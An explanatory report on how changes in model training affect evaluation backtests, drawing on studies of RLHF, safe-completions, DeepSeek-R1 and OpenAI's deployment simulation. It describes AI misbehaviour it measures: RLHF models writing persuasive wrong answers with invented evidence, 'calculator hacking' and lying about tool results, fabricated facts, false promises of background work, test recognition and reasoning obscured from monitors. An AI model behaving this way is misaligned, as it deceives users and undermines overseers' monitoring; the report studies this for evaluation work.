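Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the last two columns only on items that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't come from the versions failing different questions. Evaluators also spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when checking programs from the RLHF version, so reduced effort doesn't explain the increase either.

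Wrong answers were harder to catch after RLHF. Before it, the question-answering model sometimes started by defending one option and finished by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and lacked the errors people usually look for. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent, yet people could easily spot its mistake.

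The newer version solved hardly any more problems than the old one, so capability growth does not explain why readers missed its subtler mistakes more often. An evaluator who saw only the readers' failures would probably blame capability. Wen and colleagues also ran RLHF with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This control shows that the cause was the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

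The model's increased ability to mislead people counts as a capability gain if the stated set of tasks includes persuasion. But the evaluator wants to forecast what happens as models get better at mathematics or programming, and a model becoming more persuasive without getting better at those tasks leads to a different forecast. The errors will grow if the developer optimizes harder for human approval, even if the next model solves no more problems.

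The experiment was limited to small models, two kinds of task, and human readers under time pressure. A language model acting as a judge might notice different flaws. The study also doesn't show whether training a judge on the new answers would restore its accuracy. Still, evaluators should measure the writing model's success directly and not infer it from how hard its mistakes are to find.

### From refusals to safe-completions

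Developers sometimes replace the reward on purpose. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on whether the request seemed harmful. For GPT-5 it switched to *safe-completions*, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how well a reply follows the safety policy ($s$) and another scores how helpful it is ($h$), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

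$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A reply counts as helpful if it either answers the question or explains the refusal and offers a safe alternative. To use invented scores, a full answer to a risky request might get helpfulness $h = 0.9$ and safety $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare apology might get $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1, and general guidance without the dangerous details might get a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the guidance.

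The resulting text looks different. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 refused a question about pyrotechnics in a single sentence but fully answered a reworded version that asked for the same information. GPT-5 answered the reworded version by declining to give the details, pointing to safety standards and offering to draft a checklist. A classifier trained to recognize refusals from o3's short apologies might well misread such a reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar move in the research literature from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, so evaluators may see this change in other developers' models.

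To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. These models differ in architecture, training data and overall capability as well as safety training, so the team also trained two models intended to differ only in safety training. An evaluator outside OpenAI could have run only the first comparison, which used released models.

In blind comparisons on requests related to illicit behaviour, people found the safe-completion model in the controlled pair more helpful in 53 per cent of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent. For GPT-5 and o3, the figures were 56 and 32 per cent. The margins are almost the same, so the change in safety training is enough to produce a difference of that size without any gain in capability.

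On openly malicious requests, an automated grader rated GPT-5's replies safe 10 percentage points more often than o3's, but the two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe. The comparison of released models is therefore not enough to attribute the 10-point gain to safe-completions. Other differences between o3 and GPT-5 could explain it, or the method could interact with capability, since Yuan and colleagues suggest that it suits stronger models especially well. Their controlled pair can't distinguish these explanations because it used a setup similar to o4-mini, a smaller model.

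### What a new data mixture changes

Changes in data can affect what a model knows, how it writes, or both at once.

A later cutoff, the date when the training data end, should mainly change a model's factual knowledge. A model with 2026 data may correctly mention a software release that a judge from 2024 has never encountered, and the judge may mark it wrong. The evaluator can check for this by separating questions that depend on recent facts from those that don't. School mathematics, for example, is almost unaffected. A later cutoff may also change wording a little, since newer web pages include more text written by language models.

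More code and mathematics in the training data should mainly change which problems the model can solve. In the earlier equations, this is a change in $M$ that works largely through $C$. It may also affect wording, for instance if the model starts to use formal notation or code in answers to ordinary questions.

Synthetic text, which other models write for use in training, is harder to classify. Worked solutions to new problems could teach a skill, while paraphrases of existing web pages would mostly pass on a writing style. Synthetic text may also reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite research by Shumailov and others in which repeated training on generated text made rare kinds of content gradually disappear.

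Distillation trains one model on the answers of another. In the Olmo 3 results, it had a large effect on success as well as wording. The pretrained model solved 56 per cent of GSM8K problems in a single attempt. The version fine-tuned on answers from the two teachers solved 92 per cent, but kept only 36 per cent of the original diversity. The pretrained model probably had most of the necessary knowledge already, since it solved at least 94 per cent of problems when given 16 attempts at each. On these fairly easy problems, distillation made the model more reliable and more uniform without teaching it much mathematics. The effect could be different on harder problems.

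The chat version's fine-tuning started from the narrowed reasoning version, dropped the thinking traces and used answers from a broader set of teachers, including three GPT models. It recovered a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues caution that retraining a narrowed model could by itself account for some of the recovery.

If the evaluator can find out which models served as teachers, a simple test is to run the judge on the teachers' answers and check whether it makes the same kinds of errors there as on the target. If it does, those errors may be due to writing habits that the target inherited from its teachers.

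### What developers disclose

Most of these checks depend on knowing what the developer did. The table compares what OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) discloses with Olmo 3's unusually complete documentation.

| What to look for | GPT-5 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and shares of training data | Broad categories, such as public web data and data from partners, with no shares or amounts | The data themselves |
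| Data cutoff | No date in the section on data and training | Evaluators can examine the published data |
| Synthetic text and teacher models | A mention of data that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate", with no teachers named | Teachers named, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Preference and safety rewards | Safe-completions, and a score for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) that served as a training reward, without its weight | Preference pairs and the method for making them |
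| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | That it took place, without a list of tasks or the amount | Prompts, code and the scoring method |
| Intermediate versions | None | Released for each stage |
| Comparisons that change one thing | One controlled pair, for safety training, in the separate paper on safe-completions | Outsiders can build their own from the released versions |

When the documents omit an item, an evaluator should enter it as "unknown", not "unchanged". Comparing the two models' answer lengths, refusal styles and frequently used words on a fixed set of prompts takes little work and can fill some of these gaps. A difference in any of these features shows that something changed, but not which stage of training changed it.

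A model's name can also refer to different models at different times. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 routes each request to a fast model or a reasoning model, and OpenAI keeps retraining the router on user behaviour, so answers collected there in different months may come from different mixtures of models. OpenAI names GPT-4o as the fast model's predecessor and o3 as the reasoning model's, which gives the evaluator two sensible pairs for a backtest. It also warns that its comparison figures for live models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. Answers saved in 2024 with an exact version name and date are therefore a safer proxy than answers collected later under the same model name.

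## Listing what changed: reasoning training and tool use

The evaluator's list also includes training a model to reason before it answers and giving it tools. Both can greatly raise task success, and both change what the output consists of. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, documented its reasoning training in enough detail to show how these two effects arise.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

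Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and repeated these steps 10,400 times:

1. **Sample.** The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, with the working first and the answer after it.
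2. **Score.** A program gives credit for a correct answer and for putting the working between the required markers. It doesn't assess the working itself.
3. **Compare.** The program compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question.
4. **Update.** Training raises the probability of the attempts that did better than average and lowers the probability of the rest, with a limit on how far one update can go.

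The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the *advantage*. For an attempt with reward $r_i$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

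The update applies to the whole attempt and can't isolate the step that led to the right answer, so any habit more common in correct attempts than in wrong ones tends to spread, even if it didn't help. Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a trivial reward matter. If all 16 attempts are correct and 4 of them earn a bonus for something else, those 4 get an advantage of 1.73 however small the bonus is.

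In the preference-training formula, a penalty keeps the model close to a fixed reference model. Guo and colleagues used a weak penalty and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, since a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. The pretrained model's tendencies are therefore a poor guide to what the finished model will write.

### One base model, three kinds of training

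DeepSeek made three finished models from V3-Base, so parameter count and pretraining can't explain the differences between them. DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary assistant trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero went through only the procedure above.

R1 had a longer course of training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the base on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, ran reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to write more examples. They fine-tuned the base again on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. They then ran a second round of reinforcement learning, with rewards for human preferences in the last 400 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the preference rewards come late because the model's reasoning skills are fragile at first.

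| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference of a model judge) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero solved twice as many competition problems as V3 but followed format instructions only about half as often. During training, its attempts grew steadily longer, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. The run took about 198 hours, so checkpoints saved little more than a day apart could differ noticeably in vocabulary.

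R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of working, then gave only the bare result. DeepSeek deliberately removed these features from R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's working in a more natural style, and V3 then rewrote more of it and translated the mixed passages. R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. Guo and colleagues caution that this vivid style reflects their own design choices and that users may trust it more than they should.

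R1-Zero and R1 are nearly level in mathematics, but when GPT-4 Turbo judged their answers to general requests against a baseline's, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. GPT-4 Turbo read only the text after the reasoning, so the long traces can't explain the gap. R1 had much more training on writing and open-ended questions, so its answers may well have been better as well as more readable.

The last round of R1's training raised its AIME score only from 78.1 to 79.8, but raised the judge's preference score from 62.1 to 87.6. An evaluator who matched the versions before and after that round on mathematics would conclude that the training method caused the rise in preference. That is probably mostly right, but the same round also raised the model's competitive programming rating from 1746 to 2029, so it changed more than style.

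### Why reasoning training is the hardest change to classify

Reasoning training updates make a model more capable, which changes its text, and they also change its text directly. When an attempt succeeds because the model checked its work, reinforcing that attempt makes the model more likely both to succeed later and to write long, self-correcting text.

At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training run, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. An evaluator with outputs from just before and just after the change would find a more capable model that also wrote much more. If a judge failed on the later outputs, the cause could be the greater capability or the greater length.

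Some features are easier to separate from success than others. Guo and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping to one language. Language mixing got steadily worse without the reward. With the reward, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores held steady and programming scores fell slightly. Language mixing was evidently mostly a by-product of training, so if a judge fails because of it, the evaluator can reasonably attribute the failure to the training method. Self-correction probably contributes much more to success, so removing it would likely lower scores more.

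Rewriting a target's answers is another way to separate their form from their content. To make R1's training examples, Guo and colleagues gave V3 the working from R1-Zero and asked for a clear solution that added no new steps. An evaluator could do the same with the target's answers and run the judge on both versions. If the judge's performance recovers on the rewritten answers, the form of the originals was probably the problem. The evaluator would have to check a sample by hand, because V3 might correct a mistake or introduce one.

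A more accurate model also changes which questions end up in the test. In the running example, each test of the judge needs one right and one wrong answer from the same model. On the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training from about 55 to 90 per cent. If every question at that level had the average success rate, the chance that two random answers formed a usable pair would fall from about 50 to 18 per cent. Usable pairs would be rarer still on easy problems, where accuracy reached 90 to 95 per cent early on. The newer model's pairs therefore come disproportionately from harder questions, even when the evaluator starts with the same list for both models. Restricting the comparison to questions that yield pairs from both models would reduce this problem.

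A model can learn to write long reasoning traces through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, so the traces alone don't show which method was used. Guo and colleagues trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47.0 on AIME 2024. Another of the same size scored 72.6 after fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples made for R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. When a new model starts writing reasoning traces, an evaluator should enter "reasoning training, type unknown" unless the developer gives more detail.

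### Training a model to reason and giving it more tokens

A developer can also raise success without further training by letting a finished model use more tokens on each question. In *majority voting*, for example, the model attempts a question many times and the system returns the most common answer. The earlier equations held the number of tokens per question fixed.

Guo and colleagues argue that extra attempts can't replace reasoning training. Voting over 64 attempts per question raised the AIME 2024 score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. R1 averaged 79.8 per cent on single attempts. On a larger set of competition problems, R1 solved 61.8 per cent using an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent using 711. Sixteen GPT-4o attempts use more tokens than one R1 attempt, but voting over 16 barely improved GPT-4o's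 score.

Their explanation is that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back. This is plausible, but GPT-4o comes from a different developer and has a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. V3 would have been a fairer comparison. It scored 39.2 on the same test, so some of the gap between GPT-4o and R1 existed before R1 was trained.

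Reasoning training changes the answers a model writes, while voting selects from answers it would have written anyway. In a backtest, voting should therefore hardly change the style, and the wrong answers that remain are the ones the model reaches most often.

The effects of training and inference compute can still be hard to separate, because training also affects how many tokens a model uses. R1 generates fewer than 100 for a question like 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 for the hardest competition problems. Voting across multiple attempts also raised its AIME score to 86.7. Evaluators should therefore save the token limit, any reasoning setting and the number of attempts with every output. Experiments that switch reasoning on and off within one model can show how much of a difference depends on that setting.

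### Traces, answers and records of actions

A chat model from 2024 usually produced a single block of text, with any working shown in the answer. A newer system may separately produce a *reasoning trace* (the thinking trace described earlier), a *final answer*, which the user reads, and a *record of actions*, which lists its tool calls and their results in order.

A proxy made of an older model's final answers contains no reasoning traces or records of actions. An evaluator could build a monitor on those answers and run it on a new model's traces, but a poor result would provide very little evidence about capability, because there would be no earlier result on a less capable model's traces to compare it with.

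Even comparing only final answers can mislead. The older model's answer included both its working and the result, but the newer model may put its working in the trace and give only a summary in its answer. A judge that learned in 2024 to look for algebra errors may then have no algebra to check. R1-Zero is the extreme case because its answer gave only the result.

Which parts of a model's output a reading system needs depends on its task. Guo and colleagues scored R1's helpfulness on the final answer alone but checked for harmful content in the reasoning trace as well. Williams and colleagues, who forecast misbehaviour in unreleased OpenAI models, tracked a category called "fabricated facts", in which a model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. Identifying a case therefore requires access to the reasoning.

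The loss is smaller for many other categories. When Williams and colleagues tested forecasts based on public conversations, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 2.5 if the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 if it couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) covered more models and also found a modest average effect, but the error roughly tripled for one category, replies that conceal the model's uncertainty.

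People outside OpenAI generally can't read the raw reasoning of its models, so they may have to use final answers. Even when traces are available, those from successive generations may not be comparable. R1's traces were partly a product of rewriting by people and by another model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that future models may reason less legibly, omit key steps or learn to obscure their intent. A monitor could then miss more misbehaviour in a newer model's traces because they contain less evidence of it, even if the misbehaviour is no subtler.

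### How tools change the output

R1 couldn't use tools. When a model can use them, its answers depend partly on things outside the model, and several of the resulting changes could affect a judge.

Search can supply facts from after a model's data cutoff, so an older model with a search engine may be able to answer questions about yesterday's news. This weakens the check suggested earlier, in which the evaluator separates questions about recent events from the rest. Search also adds citations, and a judge that can't open the links may score an answer higher for having them, even when the cited page doesn't support the claim.

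A model that runs code to do calculations will make fewer arithmetic errors, so a larger share of its remaining errors will come from setting up the problem wrongly. These setup errors may well be harder to spot, because the calculations that follow are correct.

The tool can also cause errors, for instance by returning an outdated page or failing to connect. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, so a failed connection can affect how the model behaves as well as the facts in its answer. If the proxy contains only final answers, the evaluator can't tell whether the model or the tool caused an error.

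The same model may also write different answers on different days, because web pages, files and network services change. An evaluator who saved only the final answers in 2024 can't recover the missing tool results by running the old model again in 2026. The evaluator has to save the results of each tool call at the time, along with the versions of any files the model worked on.

The list should have separate entries for access to a tool and training to use it. Connecting a search engine can raise a model's success rate without changing the model. For example, Guo and colleagues expected web access to substantially improve R1's score on a test of graduate-level science. Training the model to use search affects when it searches, what it does with the results and how it describes them to the user.

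Those descriptions aren't always accurate. Williams and colleagues label replies that misstate or invent a tool's results "lying about tools." The rate was 65 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 207 for GPT-5.4. The increase shows that this kind of behavior can become about three times as common between two releases only a few months apart, but it doesn't show whether capability or training was responsible.

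Older conversations without tools are a weak basis for forecasting such behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared how often the models misbehaved with the rates in real use. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories they considered most relevant to longer tasks with tools as for the others. The old conversations were mostly short chats, so the models had few chances to behave as they would on a long task.

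### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, shows why a record of actions matters. Suppose a user asks for 17 per cent of 2,340. The model enters the calculation into its browser tool, gets 397.8, and behaves as though it had searched for information. Someone who reads only the answer sees the correct number but gets the false impression that the model did research. The tool call shows that the model used the browser as a calculator.

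Sheahan and Carroll say the model "learned to invoke search superficially as if it were a calculator". If so, some part of its training must have rewarded the behaviour, but they don't identify which.

A small bonus could be enough to teach a model to search needlessly. If a model already gets simple sums right every time, and its training includes a small bonus for using search, the bonus is the only difference in reward between its attempts at those sums. Under DeepSeek's procedure, the attempts with a pointless search would then be reinforced as strongly as correct answers to a difficult problem. This example is invented, and OpenAI's reward and algorithm may have been quite different.

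Evidence from later releases also fits a training explanation better than a steady effect of capability. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misbehaviour OpenAI measured across the releases it compared. The rate fell to 11 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2, then rose to 35 in GPT-5.4, an increase OpenAI's forecast missed badly. The drop would be hard to explain if the behaviour simply grew with capability. Changes in training could explain both the drop and the rise, but so could changes in the tools or in what users asked.

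Users' requests are unlikely to explain why calculator hacking first appeared. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.1 continue public conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users had held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 long before the behaviour emerged. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the one in its actual deployment. A judge built on the original replies, however, would have had no examples of the behaviour to learn from.

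## Ruling out errors in the test itself

A backtest can also fail for reasons unrelated to the newer model's capability or training. The judge in the running example picked the better answer 80 per cent of the time on 2024 answers and 70 per cent of the time on 2026 answers. The evaluator collected those answers two years apart and may not have collected them the same way. The second batch may have used a different temperature (the setting for how random each choice of token is), a longer token limit, or a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The newer model may have had a search tool, and someone else may have labelled the second batch.

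The most direct check is to collect the older model's answers again with the 2026 set-up. Suppose the judge gets 76 per cent on this new batch. The 2024 model is the same as before, so 4 of the ten points come from the test, and only the other 6 need an explanation in terms of capability or training. If the judge got 70 per cent, there would be nothing left to explain. (These percentages are invented too.)

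This check works only if the exact 2024 version is still available, which is easier to guarantee with downloadable models than with a commercial service. The best-documented example comes from OpenAI, which can rerun its own older models and knows how they behaved in real use.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI tried a forecasting method called deployment simulation on its GPT-5 models. A new model writes the next reply in conversations that users held with an older one. Williams and colleagues write $X \to Y$ for a simulation in which model $X$ replies to conversations from model $Y$'s deployment. For example, 5.4→5.2 means GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. For a given kind of misbehaviour, $r(X \to Y)$ is the share of simulated replies that show it, and $r(X)$ is the share in $X$'s real deployment, which OpenAI calls production.

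GPT-5.4 is the reading system, and GPT-5.2's conversations are the proxy for those people would later have with GPT-5.4. The forecast was $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$. When the forecast was wrong, Williams and colleagues used three comparisons to find out why.

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4→5.4 against GPT-5.4 in production | The environment: sampling software, settings and tools | Environment error |
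| 5.4→5.2 against 5.4→5.4 | The conversations | Error from using older conversations |
| 5.4→5.2 against GPT-5.4 in production | Both | Full forecast error |

They express each error as the larger rate divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. To see how the parts fit together, it helps to keep the direction of each error:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}.$$

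The left side is the full error. The first factor on the right comes from the environment and the second from the conversations. If the simulated environment halves the rate of some behaviour and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right. An evaluator who checked only the forecast would conclude that the older conversations were a good proxy, and might be surprised when fixing the environment made the forecast double the true rate.

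The split also has the same weakness as the two-by-two example, because the environment may distort replies to some conversations more than others. Measuring that interaction would require running GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations in a perfect copy of the production environment, which the simulation did not provide.

### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 were with each of three earlier models. They used GPT-5 to label the final reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tools. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

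They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used *challenging prompts*, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

Simulation did better than challenging prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Three releases yielded 13 comparable cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent), and challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the challenging-prompt failures concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those cases, simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and challenging prompts in 7 out of 10. The advantage is encouraging, but it rests on very few cases.

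Predicting the actual rates for GPT-5.4 was harder. Simulation came closer than assuming unchanged rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average. A method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time ($p = 0.66$). This is partly because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes "no change" a good forecast. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation came closer for 8.

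The table gives four of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average depends heavily on a few rows. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, which gives common behaviours more weight. The large loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancels the large gain on lying about tools. Calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search, accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining net loss.

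The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. The three comparisons suggest that this error came mostly from the environment, though an evaluator who had only the forecast and the outcome might attribute it to GPT-5.4's training or to what people asked it to do. Williams and colleagues calculate that if they had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The older conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most about 2.5 in the calculator hacking error, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of about 8 or more.

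They suspect the main cause was sampling software that differed from what was used in production, and say they have since fixed this. They didn't test that explanation on its own, but such a fault could easily affect a behaviour that depends on how a browser tool responds.

### Changing the test after the release

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit the results. But a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts.

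The test of whether simulation beat challenging prompts at predicting rates gave an inconclusive $p = 0.13$ with the March forecasts and $p = 0.006$ with the revised April forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a programming mistake that had made the challenging-prompt estimates worse. Correcting it raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047, and the team says this final result should not count as confirmation.

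They also found a copying error. The analysis had used 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 for GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was.

The evidence that simulation beat challenging prompts went from weak to strong to borderline, though neither model changed in that time. Similar errors can enter an ordinary backtest at just as many points, and few evaluators register their forecasts or publish a record of their corrections.

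### Comparing one simulation with another

An evaluator who can't remove an environment error may be able to make it affect both sides of the comparison. For example, Williams and colleagues found that in production GPT-5.2 produced 56.0 harassing replies per 100,000 and GPT-5.4 produced 63.4, a rise of 13 per cent. The simulated rates were 37.6 and 36.5. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's production rate would give a fall of 35 per cent. Comparing the two simulated rates gives a fall of 3 per cent, which is still in the wrong direction but much closer to the true change.

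OpenAI has since adopted this approach. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, compares a simulation of the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a simulation of GPT-5.5. If the environment multiplies both rates by the same factor, the factor cancels out.

An error in the test won't always affect both models by the same factor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported a rise in fabricated facts but warned that the process for removing personal details from conversations might be causing false positives, possibly at different rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. A badly simulated tool will also affect a newer model's results more if that model uses tools more often. Comparing two simulations is a good default, but the evaluator still needs to compare at least one of them with reality.

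For GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared simulated replies to the model's own conversations with its real ones. The median error was 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving the user. OpenAI then checked which of these errors could be due to chance. If a behaviour appears $k_1$ times in one sample and $k_2$ times in the other, and the true rates are equal, the measured rates will differ by less than a factor of

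$$\exp\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_1} + \frac{1}{k_2}}\right)$$

about 90 per cent of the time. With 10 cases in each sample, the factor is about 2.1. With 100 in each, it is about 1.26. A doubling between generations therefore means very little if it is based on 10 cases. OpenAI found that chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content but not several of those for misaligned behaviour.

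The same card reports a drop in a monitor's score that may be mostly noise. OpenAI tested whether a monitor that read only a model's reasoning could detect when the model falsely promised to keep working in the background. The monitor scored lower on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5. But the newer model made such promises much less often, so each GPT-5.6 Sol measurement included only two to five of them, and those were unusually hard to detect. The lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that the monitor had become worse at detecting them.

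Rates can also change considerably under the same model name. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more within a deployment than from one model to the next. Only the largest changes between models clearly exceeded the largest changes within a deployment. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during this period, so the variation doesn't come from users alone. An evaluator who takes one batch from each model could easily mistake ordinary weekly variation for a difference between generations.

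### Tools and signs of a test

Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. Files and web pages change, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to write the tools' responses. They tried this by having GPT-5.5 do about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had originally given to GPT-5.4.

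To measure realism, they showed a separate model one real and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. When the tool simulator had no extra information, the model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

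The original run is especially useful because it lets the simulator repeat temporary failures, which often lead to misbehaviour. It helps less when the new model takes a very different route through the task. A score near 50 per cent shows only that this particular model couldn't tell the runs apart. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones, which is stronger evidence.

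An evaluator with fewer resources can give both models the same saved tool results when their calls match. When the calls don't match, excluding the task and reporting how many were excluded is better than letting each model search a different version of the web.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether various conversations came from tests, it said yes for 5.4 per cent of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. It said yes for at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file name seemed to reveal the tests. If the proxy consists of ordinary conversations and the target answers come from a conventional test, this difference alone could change the text.

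### When the grader is wrong

The *grader*, which can be a person, a program or another model, supplies the correct labels. It is separate from the reading system, but its mistakes can look like the reading system's failures. In the running example, the grader compares each mathematics answer with a known solution. If the older model writes ¾ and the newer one writes 0.75, a crude program may mark the newer answer wrong. The judge then loses a point for picking that answer, even though it is correct.

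Mistakes by model graders are less obvious. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on challenging prompts about hate, 86.8 per cent of its replies were rated safe, down from 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Without that investigation, the lower score would have looked like a clear sign that the newer model was less safe.

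Differences in answer length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 60.7. But GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5.2's only 2,645, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI estimated the effect of length by running several models at different levels of verbosity. When it adjusted the scores for length, GPT-5.1 fell to 50.9 and GPT-5.2 to 56.8. Some of the extra text may have been useful to patients, so the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, and the evaluator should report both sets of scores.

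Published scores for the same model can also change. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 replied safely to 97.9 per cent of challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing, compared with 97.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. In its July report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the same figure for GPT-5.4 but 94.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. A later version of GPT-5.5 or ordinary variation in the test could explain the drop. An evaluator would reach opposite conclusions about which of the two models was safer depending on which report they read.

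OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from different reports are generally not comparable because the policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the test incorrectly. The safest course is to keep all raw outputs and run the same grader over both sets on the same day.

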